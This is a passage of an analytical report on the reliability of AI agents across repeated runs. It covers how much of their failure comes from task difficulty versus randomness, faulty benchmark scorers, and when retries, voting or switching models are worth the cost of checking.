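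The intraclass correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. A benchmark that every model passes can't be used to compare models, so benchmark builders look for tasks near the limit of what agents can do, where outcomes vary most between runs. A company's ordinary work probably includes many more tasks that the agent always gets right, and adding such tasks raises the intraclass correlation. The 90 routine tasks that the company added to the mixed agent's list would raise it from 0.67 to 0.78.

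### How much of the gap comes from tasks

The calculation that gave a range for GPT-5 also works for the other studies. It uses the share of tasks whose runs disagreed and the overall success rate. The 0.78 is the only coefficient in the table that the researchers published themselves.

| Study | Agent | Tasks | Runs per task | Share of variation between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5 | 1.5 to 3 hours long | 6 | 0.66 to 0.76 |
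| Fithian | 26 AI systems | 228 | about 6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Five agents on Terminal-Bench | 66 | 5 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 500 | 10 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 10 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 107 | 3 | 0.48 |
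| Peng and colleagues | 13 agents | 97 | 3 | 0.4 or more |

Only the first two rows compare tasks of equal length. The others pool short and long tasks, or easy and hard ones, which raises the share of variation that lies between tasks. For most agents, that share is between half and three quarters.

The reliability gap is a ratio of task lengths, so converting a share of the variation in outcomes into a share of the gap requires the earlier equation, (1.81/b)² = R² + D² + E². It splits the spread behind the fitted slope b into run-to-run randomness (R), scatter in difficulty (D) and error in the human times (E). For GPT-5's gap of 5.5, the total is about 5.0. If the three sources of spread follow bell curves, an intraclass correlation of r on tasks where the agent has an even chance of success means that a share sin(πr/2) of this total comes from differences between tasks. With r = 2/3,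 the share is sin 60°, or 0.87. Randomness accounts for the other 0.13, so R² is about 0.7.

This is much smaller than the one third of the variation in outcomes that lies within tasks. The shares differ because success or failure is a coarse measure, so a little randomness is enough to make the result uncertain on any task near the limit of the agent's ability.

The logarithm of the gap is proportional to the square root of the total variance. With randomness alone, GPT-5's gap would therefore be 5.5^0.37, or about 1.9. With only task differences and timing errors, it would be 5.5^0.93, or about 4.9, which is close to the full gap of 5.5. If r is 0.4, the bottom of the range from Nguyen and Fithian's figures, randomness alone would produce a gap of about 3.

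Some of the apparent difference between tasks comes from error in their recorded lengths, E², which Barry estimates at 0.6 to 1.1. Subtracting this and the 0.7 for randomness from 5.0 leaves 3.2 to 3.7 for D². Real differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would therefore account for about two thirds to three quarters of the spread behind GPT-5's gap.

The calculation assumes that the pattern at about two hours also holds at 25 minutes, GPT-5's 80 percent horizon. It also ignores occasional failures on very short tasks, which accounted for more than half of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had the same split into thirds as GPT-5, randomness alone would give it a gap of about 2.3 instead of ten, but GPT-5's split is weak evidence about a model whose curve has a different shape.

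## What makes a failure repeat

A failure tends to repeat when its cause stays the same from run to run. Such causes include the agent's skills, the wording of the task, the program that scores the result, and the setup (the tools, permissions and time the agent gets). The text the model samples, the state of the computer it works on and the plan it settles on can all change between runs, which makes outcomes vary. The mixed agent fails the same 30 of the company's 90 tasks every time, but those failures could have quite different causes. A manager who assumes that the agent lacks the skill may give up on tasks it would complete with a clearer instruction.

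### Failures built into the agent, the task or the setup

The simplest cause of a repeated failure is a missing skill. METR attributes agents' very short time horizons on screen-based work partly to poor perception. An agent that can't read a chart in one run will misread it in the next.

A repeated failure doesn't prove that a skill is missing, because a quirk of one task can also make an agent fail repeatedly. *ProbeAgent* (2026) checks for this by running the agent on sibling tasks, which allow the same error but differ in incidental details. The method attributes the error to the agent if it recurs in a large enough share of the siblings, and to the original task if it never recurs.

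Some agents misread an instruction the same way every time. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues also used. The agent submits a code change (a patch), and automatic tests decide whether it works. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and all five patches failed. In one of Mehta's cases, the right fix was to delete four lines that silently converted a user's data to another format. Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it in all five runs, and GPT-5 made the same mistake.

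Mehta shows that wrong patches for the same task resemble each other far more than patches for different tasks do. That is weak evidence, since any two attempts at one bug usually edit the same code. The attempts to fix the problem provide stronger evidence. When Mehta had the agents state their understanding of the bug before editing anything, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4 to 46.0 percent and Claude's from 65.2 to 64.8 percent. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0 percent, though the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16.

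Failures caused by time limits are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed runs on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench ended because time ran out. The share was 68 percent in one scaffold and 18 percent in another. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in a simpler one, mostly because it was too slow in the simpler one. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long.

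A time limit causes the same failure on every run if the task always takes the agent longer than the limit, but the failures look random if the agent's running time varies around it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench reported that Claude Sonnet 5's running times varied widely and that it sometimes ran out of time.

### What differs between runs

A very small difference in sampled text can change whether an agent solves a task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, both at temperature zero, that were identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code, while in the second it planned to check the source code in general. In the first run, it looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be, and later inserted its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory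 and solved the task.

It is less clear how often an early difference decides the result. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied 22 models that each tried 108 office and software tasks three times. In 515 of 2,286 pairings of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Lee compared the tools used in each run with the tools used in most of the successful runs by other developers' models. Successful runs stayed closer to those common tools than failed runs did, but only in the second half of a run. Runs that started with a less common tool succeeded 51 percent of the time, so the first tool choice doesn't seem to have mattered.

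Lee's measure records which tools an agent used but not what it did with them. It would not distinguish between the openings of the two Qwen runs, which both used the command line. A failing run may also use unusual tools because it is already going wrong, in which case the drift is partly a symptom of the failure.

### Experiments on computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several of these causes by varying them. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of agents operating an ordinary desktop computer, and ran each task three times per condition. They started with a strong agent based on GPT-5. In ten runs, it completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent in all ten.

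The first experiment removed the randomness in decoding, the step where a model chooses its next token. Three small open models ran at temperature zero, on software that gives the same output regardless of what other requests the server is handling. In another condition, each model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then followed that plan in every run. The first figure in each cell below is the success rate in a single run, and the second is the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

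| Model | Usual sampling | No decoding randomness | No decoding randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

The two figures in the middle column differ, so something besides sampling, presumably the desktop itself, still varied between runs. Removing the sampling randomness made two models more reliable and Qwen less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen isn't quite as expected. The fixed plan helped little, probably because the model wrote it before trying the task, so a bad plan was repeated in every run.

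The other experiments used three stronger models.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, plans from earlier runs | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |
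| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with feedback | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone. They clearly hurt only Claude, the most consistent of the three.

To make the instructions clearer, GPT-5 read each task's scoring program and rewrote the instruction to include whatever the program checked. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and 5 had made it too easy. With the clearer instructions, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in a single run rose about 10 points and the share it completed in all three runs rose 12, so most of its gain came from tasks that it now completed every time. Kimi gained 5 points in a single run but only 2.5 in all three.

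In the retry conditions, an agent that failed could try again. Some agents were told only that they had failed, while others were told what was wrong by a language model that played the user and had access to what the scorer expected. In one task, Kimi was asked to add a note to a slide and added a comment, but the scorer checked for speaker notes. It succeeded after one round of feedback. GPT-5 did better in one run with a clear instruction than with up to five retries without an explanation, while Kimi did better with the retries. This suggests that misreadings caused a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Kimi's, which were more often due to chance.

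The planning experiment began with the clearer instructions. A model compared each task's successful and failed runs, knowing which were which, and wrote advice for the next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's rate of success in a single run had risen by 4 points and its rate of success in all three runs by 7.5 points, so it was consistently solving some tasks that it had solved only occasionally before. Claude got worse after the first round and then recovered to about where it had started. Kimi's gain after two rounds was not statistically significant.

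### Scorers that reject correct work

Some of the gains from clearer instructions came from working around a faulty scorer. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to find the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen and save them in a document. The scoring program accepted only documents with exactly three items, so the agent failed all three runs. After the instruction was changed to ask for three addresses, the agent succeeded every time. In another task, the user wanted to turn off a setting called "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off dimming and failed because the scorer checked a different setting.

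Such faults are common among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that are hard for models. Each task comes from a real fix to an open-source project and uses the tests that accompanied that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 tasks (59.4 percent) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

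In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original fix repaired three bugs, and the tests check all three.

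These 82 flawed tasks are 16 percent of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks the engineers didn't review. They could explain many repeated failures. Devstral-2, for example, failed almost a quarter of the 500 tasks in all five runs. If it always failed the 82 flawed tasks, they would account for more than two thirds of those repeated failures, and removing them would lower the share of variation that lies between tasks from 0.69–0.75 to 0.53–0.62. Devstral-2 may have passed some of them, in which case the drop would be smaller.

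Mehta's results may have the same problem. At a rate of 16 percent, about eight of the 50 tasks would be flawed, which is also the number that none of the four models solved, though these may not be the same tasks. The 16 tasks on which only one model repeatedly submitted wrong patches are better evidence of misreading, since at least some of the other models behaved differently on them.

A model can also pass a flawed task from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included the Django release that introduced a parameter the tests required but the description didn't clearly call for. Claude Opus 4.5 could recall the four lines in Mehta's data-conversion example word for word. A later model that fixes that bug may be remembering the answer.

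OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the 731 public tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, so a scoring fault can also produce a consistent success.

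### How failures change type

Repairing a benchmark can turn a consistent failure into a frequent success without any change to the agent. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On five of them, success rates rose from 15 percent or less to more than 50 percent, mainly because the scorer had been rejecting valid solutions. Twelve of the 28 tasks had stopped working properly after release because a software package or web page they relied on had changed, which can turn successes into failures.

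When the same model uses more reasoning effort, it completes some tasks more often and others less often. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, had GPT-6 Astra find its way through simulated buildings on 100 tasks, running each task three times at medium and three times at "ultra" reasoning effort. Of the 14 tasks it failed in every medium run, it completed six at least once at ultra. It also failed one ultra run on each of three tasks it had always completed at medium, and all three ultra runs on a task it had completed twice at medium. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each task was run only three times per setting.

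The company could see the same thing with its mixed agent. Suppose that of the 30 tasks the agent always fails, ten have a faulty scorer, ten have an ambiguous instruction and ten are too hard. When the company corrects the scorers, it finds that the agent was already completing those ten tasks correctly. Clearer instructions give the agent an even chance of completing the next ten, and a newer model gives it an even chance of completing the last ten. Finally, better planning makes the agent reliable on 40 of the 50 uncertain tasks.

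| After each change | Always succeeds | Even chance | Always fails | Success rate | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Scorers corrected | 40 | 30 | 20 | 61% | 0.65 |
| Instructions clarified | 40 | 40 | 10 | 67% | 0.50 |
| Newer model | 40 | 50 | 0 | 72% | 0.31 |
| Better planning | 80 | 10 | 0 | 94% | 0.47 |

The success rate rises at every step, but the intraclass correlation falls by more than half and then rises again. In the last row, every remaining failure is due to chance, yet almost half of the variation is still between tasks because all the failures occur on the same ten tasks.

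A measured split therefore describes one agent in one setup on one date. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions on a similar principle. If a new version changes the instructions, tools or time limits, agents must run the tasks again, but if only the scorer changes, regrading the old runs is enough. Earlier results don't carry over to version 4.0, which set a time limit of eight hours for every task, fixed 19 tasks and removed two that every model in the latest generation had solved in all five runs.

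## The value of running the agent again

When the company's agent fails a two-hour task, someone can run it again or do the work by hand. Running it again helps only if somebody notices the failure and the next run has a real chance of succeeding. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives a small-scale example of why the second condition matters. In one experiment, a coding agent's scaffold automatically repeated certain failed queries up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. The repeats succeeded whenever the fault was temporary and failed in all 101 cases where it persisted.

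When a whole run fails once, the company can't tell whether the cause will persist. It can only estimate the chance that the next run succeeds.

### The chance of success after a failure

Suppose a task has failed n times in n independent runs. Averaged over all tasks, the probability of n failures is E[(1 − p)^n], and the probability of n failures followed by a success is E[p(1 − p)^n]. Therefore

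chance of success after n failures = E[p(1 − p)^n] / E[(1 − p)^n]

The random agent has p = 0.5 on every task, so its chance of succeeding on the next run stays at 1/2 however often it has failed. The split agent fails only on tasks with p = 0, so its chance drops to zero after one failure.

On average, the mixed agent fails 45 of the 90 tasks on its first run: the 30 it can never do and 15 of the 30 uncertain ones. A second run of those 45 tasks solves half of the 15 uncertain ones, so the chance that it solves a given failed task is 7.5/45, or 1/6. That leaves 37.5 tasks, of which 7.5 are uncertain. A third run solves 3.75 of them, so the chance falls to 3.75/37.5, or 1/10. After three failures, the chance that a fourth run succeeds is 1/18.

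The last column below is for an agent whose p follows the beta distribution that matched GPT-5's results on tasks near its limit.

| Failures so far | Random | Split | Mixed | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 6 | 50% | 0 | 0.8% | 3% |

The first retry has a simpler formula. The probability that one run fails and the next succeeds is E[p(1 − p)], which is the variance within tasks. For an agent with overall success rate μ and intraclass correlation r, that variance is (1 − r)μ(1 − μ). Dividing by the failure rate, 1 − μ, gives

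chance of success after one failure = μ(1 − r)

One failure therefore lowers the agent's chance of success by exactly the fraction r. For most of the agents in the repeated-run studies, r was between a half and three quarters, so a second run on a failed task was a quarter to a half as likely to succeed as a first run on a new task.

### When to stop

A person needs two hours to do one of the company's tasks and 15 minutes to check a result. If computing is cheap, a retry costs 15 minutes and saves two hours when it succeeds. It is worth making as long as

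chance of success × human time saved > time to check

With these numbers, a retry is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 15/120, or 1/8. After one failure, a retry by the mixed agent saves 120/6 = 20 minutes on average and takes 15. After two failures, a retry saves 12 minutes on average and still takes 15. The company should therefore retry the mixed agent and the agent with the beta distribution at most once. It should not retry the split agent, and it should rerun the random agent until it succeeds.

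Deciding whether to run the agent again only requires considering the next run. If runs are independent and each task has a fixed success probability p, the chance of success never rises after another failure, so if the next run isn't worth making, no later run is either.

Quicker checks justify more retries. If an automatic test cut the human time to one minute, the threshold would fall to 1/120. It would then be worth retrying the mixed agent up to five times and the beta agent up to 25, because the beta agent has some chance of success on every task. With checks this quick, the right number of retries depends on which kind of agent it is, which is hard to tell because the two look alike after one or two failures.

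Computing costs also rise with each round of failures. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) studied a policy that resets the agent's workspace after each failure and tries again, up to a limit, without telling the agent what went wrong. If p is the same for every task and every attempt costs the same, the cost per completed task doesn't depend on the limit. If p differs between tasks, Huang shows that retrying never lowers the cost per completed task and each further completion costs at least as much as the one before.

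Raising one coding agent's limit from one attempt to four increased the share of tasks it completed from 59.7 to 70.0 percent. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have completed 97 percent. The cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32, but this understates the cost of the retries. Spending per attempted task rose from about $0.42 to $0.92, so each additional completion cost about $4.90. That is far less than two hours of a professional's pay. For work like this, the cost of checking usually matters more than the cost of computing, unless the check is automatic, as it was in Huang's data.

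Agents with similar scores can gain very different amounts from retries. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran each model four times on 69 long coding tasks, in which the agent keeps building on its own earlier code.

| Model | Success in one run | At least one success in four | Same, if p were equal on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
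| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |

Gemini 4 Argon is little more than half as likely as Fable 5.1 to succeed in one run, but it completes more tasks when each model gets four runs at a task. If a program can check the result, the less reliable model may be the better choice.

Retries helped much less in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), which ran Qwen3.8-Max three times on about 3,000 tasks involving scientific software. The first run solved 685. The other two solved only 7 percent (153) of the roughly 2,300 tasks that the first had failed. Conditions may have changed between runs, since the two later runs together had 737 successes, barely more than the first run alone. But in 20 of the 46 task families, no run solved any task.

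### Hundreds of attempts

The classic study of running a model many times is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each of 300 software repairs. The share of repairs it solved at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent in one attempt. If the chance of success on each attempt had been 15.9 percent for every task, 27 attempts would have solved 99 percent of them.

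On most of their tests, which also covered mathematics and programming contests, the results roughly followed the curve

−log(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. Once an agent has solved most tasks, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the share still unsolved. The unsolved share then falls as a power law, which means that every doubling of the number of attempts reduces it by the same factor.

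The share of tasks left unsolved falls surprisingly slowly as the agent makes more attempts. For a single task with success probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how fast progress on each task can add up to slow progress overall. After k attempts, an agent has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and probably not solved those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which depends on how many very hard tasks there are.

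Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which equals 1/(k + 1). It is 1/2 after one attempt, 1/11 after ten and 1/101 after a hundred. The random agent, which has the same success rate in one run, would leave fewer than one task in a thousand unsolved after ten attempts.

More generally, if the density of tasks with success probability p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, its converse, so a power law in the results implies this pattern among the hardest tasks. When they tested the small open Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the success probabilities had the predicted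 long tail close to zero.

The power law simplifies the stopping rule. If the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), the chance that the next run succeeds after n failures is about b/n, so the company should stop after about b × (time saved / time to check) failures. The beta distribution for GPT-5 has b = 0.21. With two hours saved and 15 minutes to check, the limit is 0.21 × 8 ≈ 1.7 failures, so a retry is worthwhile after one failure but not after two, as before.

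A true power law also implies that the agent would eventually solve every task, but this isn't true of some tasks. In Brown and colleagues' tests, none of the Pythia models solved any programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, solved all but one of about 127 school mathematics problems within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for the remaining one was wrong.

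### Forecasting retries from a few runs

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that it is risky to forecast the results of hundreds of attempts from a few. If p is a task's chance of success and an evaluator runs each task n times, the success counts determine the averages across tasks of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but not of higher powers. Pass@k depends on powers up to p^k, so the evaluator can measure it directly only for k up to n. For larger k, the estimate depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of p, no matter how many tasks there are.

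They used Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts per problem to measure how much this matters. For each model, they calculated what share of problems could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem and assuming unlimited problems of the same kind.

| Model and problems | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts |
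|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% |
| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming contests | 71% | 50% to 78% |

Predictions from a beta distribution can also be badly wrong. When Singh and Singh fitted one to 64 attempts per problem, it predicted that 0.001 percent of the school mathematics problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure was about 200 times higher, because one problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and the model solved all the others easily.

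The same limit applies to the stopping rule. Estimating the chance of success after one failure takes two runs per task on a sample of tasks, and estimating it after two failures takes three. Six runs per task, as in METR's data, are enough to estimate it after up to five failures. The bottom row of the first table, for six failures, therefore depends on the assumed distribution. A company that checks results by hand rarely needs more than three runs per task to decide when to stop retrying, because it will seldom retry more than once or twice.

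### The retry model in GDPval

OpenAI used a retry formula to estimate how much time AI saves professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, in which experts compare a model's output with a professional's. The professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing an output took 109 minutes. Experts rated GPT-5's output better than the professional's 39 percent of the time.

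In one scenario, a professional asks the model for an output, reviews it and asks again if it isn't good enough. After n failures the professional does the task alone. With H for the time to do the task, M for the model's time, R for the review time and w for the win rate, the expected time is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n) / w + (1 − w)^n × H

The formula uses the same chance of success, w, for every try, whatever happened on earlier ones. Patwardhan and colleagues write it for a single task, where this is reasonable if the tries are independent. But to get their published figure of 1.39 times the speed of working alone, they apply the average win rate of 39 percent to every task and allow unlimited tries, which in effect treats GPT-5 as a random agent. The expected time is then 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, and 404/291 is 1.39.

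The table shows what the same times would mean for the company's random and mixed agents, which both succeed in half of their runs.

| Tries allowed | Speed-up, random agent | Speed-up, mixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28× | 1.28× |
| 2 | 1.49× | 1.19× |
| 3 | 1.62× | 1.09× |
| 4 | 1.70× | 1.00× |
| Unlimited | 1.78× | Never finishes a third of the tasks |

Reviewing takes so long in GDPval that another try is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 28 percent (113.5/404). Every retry of the random agent meets this threshold and helps. The mixed agent's chance is 17 percent after one failure, so every retry hurts.

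After GPT-5 fails a task once, the chance that a second try succeeds is 0.39(1 − r), where r is the intraclass correlation, so a second try saves time only if r is below 0.28. Nobody has published r for GDPval, though OpenAI had three outputs per model for each task, which is enough to estimate it. If r were two thirds, allowing a second try would reduce the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.02.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is simplified, but say in a footnote that it probably penalises the model too much, because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing. The experiments on computer use showed that feedback does help agents. But for the mixed agent, better prompts would have to raise the chance of success from 17 to more than 28 percent before a second try saved any time.

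The 39 percent win rate also reflects a strict standard, since an output that is usable but worse than the professional's counts as a failure. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the one-try figure without assuming that a professional redoes every failed draft from scratch. The speed-up then ranges from 1.12 to 3.56, with the upper end applying if no draft needs any work after review. Lijo also points out that GDPval assumes perfect review. With retries, review mistakes do more harm than in a single run.

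### Retries and false passes

Suppose that a check wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad results, independently each time. If an agent tries an impossible task ten times, the probability that the check accepts at least one of its results is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

The effect across all 90 tasks is smaller, but it grows with every round. The table shows the expected results if the company reruns the mixed agent until the check accepts a result or the agent reaches a limit. The check never rejects a correct result.

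| Maximum runs per task | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 2 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 5 | 58.6 | 3.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 59.4 | 6.1 | 9% |

Going from five runs to ten adds 0.8 correct results and 2.6 wrong ones. From the sixth run onward, a newly accepted result is more likely to be wrong than right, because nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the agent can't do.

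*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a general formula for the chance that the first accepted result on a single task is wrong. If each attempt has probability a of producing a correct result that is accepted, and probability b of producing a wrong result that is accepted, that chance is b/(a + b). With a 2 percent false pass rate, the first accepted result is wrong 2 percent of the time for a task with success probability p = 0.5, 28 percent of the time for one with p = 0.05, and 100 percent of the time for an impossible one.

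*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in language models writing short programs. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more common on the harder tasks that remained. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was low even if computing was free.

A false pass rate of 2 percent is hard to achieve. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that check mathematics answers, reports one that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but also rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. On a different test, a language model acting as the checker accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts at an impossible task would produce at least one false pass 98 percent of the time.

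The 18 percent figure assumes that the check errs at random. If the check instead makes the same mistake every time, its errors behave like the split agent's failures. When an agent always submits the same bad result and a loose test always accepts it, the false pass happens on the first run and retries add no others. For a given average false pass rate, independent errors are therefore the worst case for repeated attempts.

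Wrong rejections tend to cluster in certain tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) had language models write programs to check agents' work, and some of those programs rejected every result for their task, right or wrong. They accounted for 88 to 96 percent of all wrong rejections. To a company using such a check, a task that the agent completes every time would look impossible, and every retry would be wasted. Checks can also wrongly accept results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of their software repair tasks had unreliable tests, which could give different verdicts on the same solution, so running an agent again sometimes just gives it another chance to pass by luck.

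### Voting

If the company has no way to check the agent's answers, it can run the agent several times and take the most common answer. This works for tasks with answers that are short and easy to compare, such as a number.

If all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer, the majority is more reliable than a single run only when p, the probability that a single run is right, is above 0.5. With three runs, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is about 0.65 when p is 0.6 and 0.35 when p is 0.4. With more runs, this probability approaches 1 when p is 0.6 and 0 when p is 0.4.

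Voting would not help any of the company's three agents. It does not change the results on tasks with p = 0 or p = 1, and when p = 0.5 the majority is still right half the time, so every agent stays at 50 percent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that average accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, depending on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 40 percent chance on the other half. One run gets 65 percent right, three votes get 66.2 percent and five get 65.4 percent. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls to 50 percent because the majority is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

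If wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. An agent that misreads a task the same way every time doesn't get this benefit. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's pass@k on competition mathematics rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the methods they tried for choosing one answer, including voting, rose by less than a percentage point, to 41.4 percent at best. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among the attempts, but it usually wasn't the most common one.

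### A fresh start, feedback or another model

The calculations so far assume that each retry starts from scratch. If the agent instead continues in the same conversation, its failed attempt stays in the text it works from. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this by giving the first attempt a success probability p₀ and every later one p₁. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1))

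If a task has p₀ = 0.5 and the failed attempt lowers p₁ to 0.3, at least one of three attempts in the same conversation succeeds 76 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for three fresh starts. But if the conversation includes an explanation of the error that raises p₁ to 0.7, the figure is 96 percent. A user should therefore usually start again with a clean workspace after a failed run, unless they can tell the agent what was wrong.

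The company could also give the failed task to a different model. In leaderboard data, models together solve many more tasks than the best one does alone, but this doesn't necessarily mean that each can solve tasks the others can't. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) shows why. Suppose that model A succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds 88 percent of the time, but at least one of two runs of A succeeds 91 percent of the time, so the gain comes entirely from having a second attempt.

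Seven recent models each tried the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified once. The best model solved 76.8 percent, and 86.8 percent were solved by at least one model. That ten-point difference was no larger than chance would produce if the models ranked in the same order on every task. Of the 994 failures, 45 percent were on 64 tasks that none of the seven solved. Given OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, some of those tasks probably have faulty tests, which switching models would not fix.

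Passing every failure of the best model to one fixed second model raised the share of solved tasks by 6.9 points, so the second model solved about 30 percent of the first one's failures. Each model had run only once, so the data can't show whether rerunning the best model would have worked as well. If the best model's intraclass correlation r is between 0.69 and 0.75, as it was for Devstral-2 on the same benchmark, the formula μ(1 − r) gives a rough estimate that a second run would solve 19 to 24 percent of its failures. Switching models would then work somewhat better than retrying, but the second model's gain depended on a perfect check for failures.

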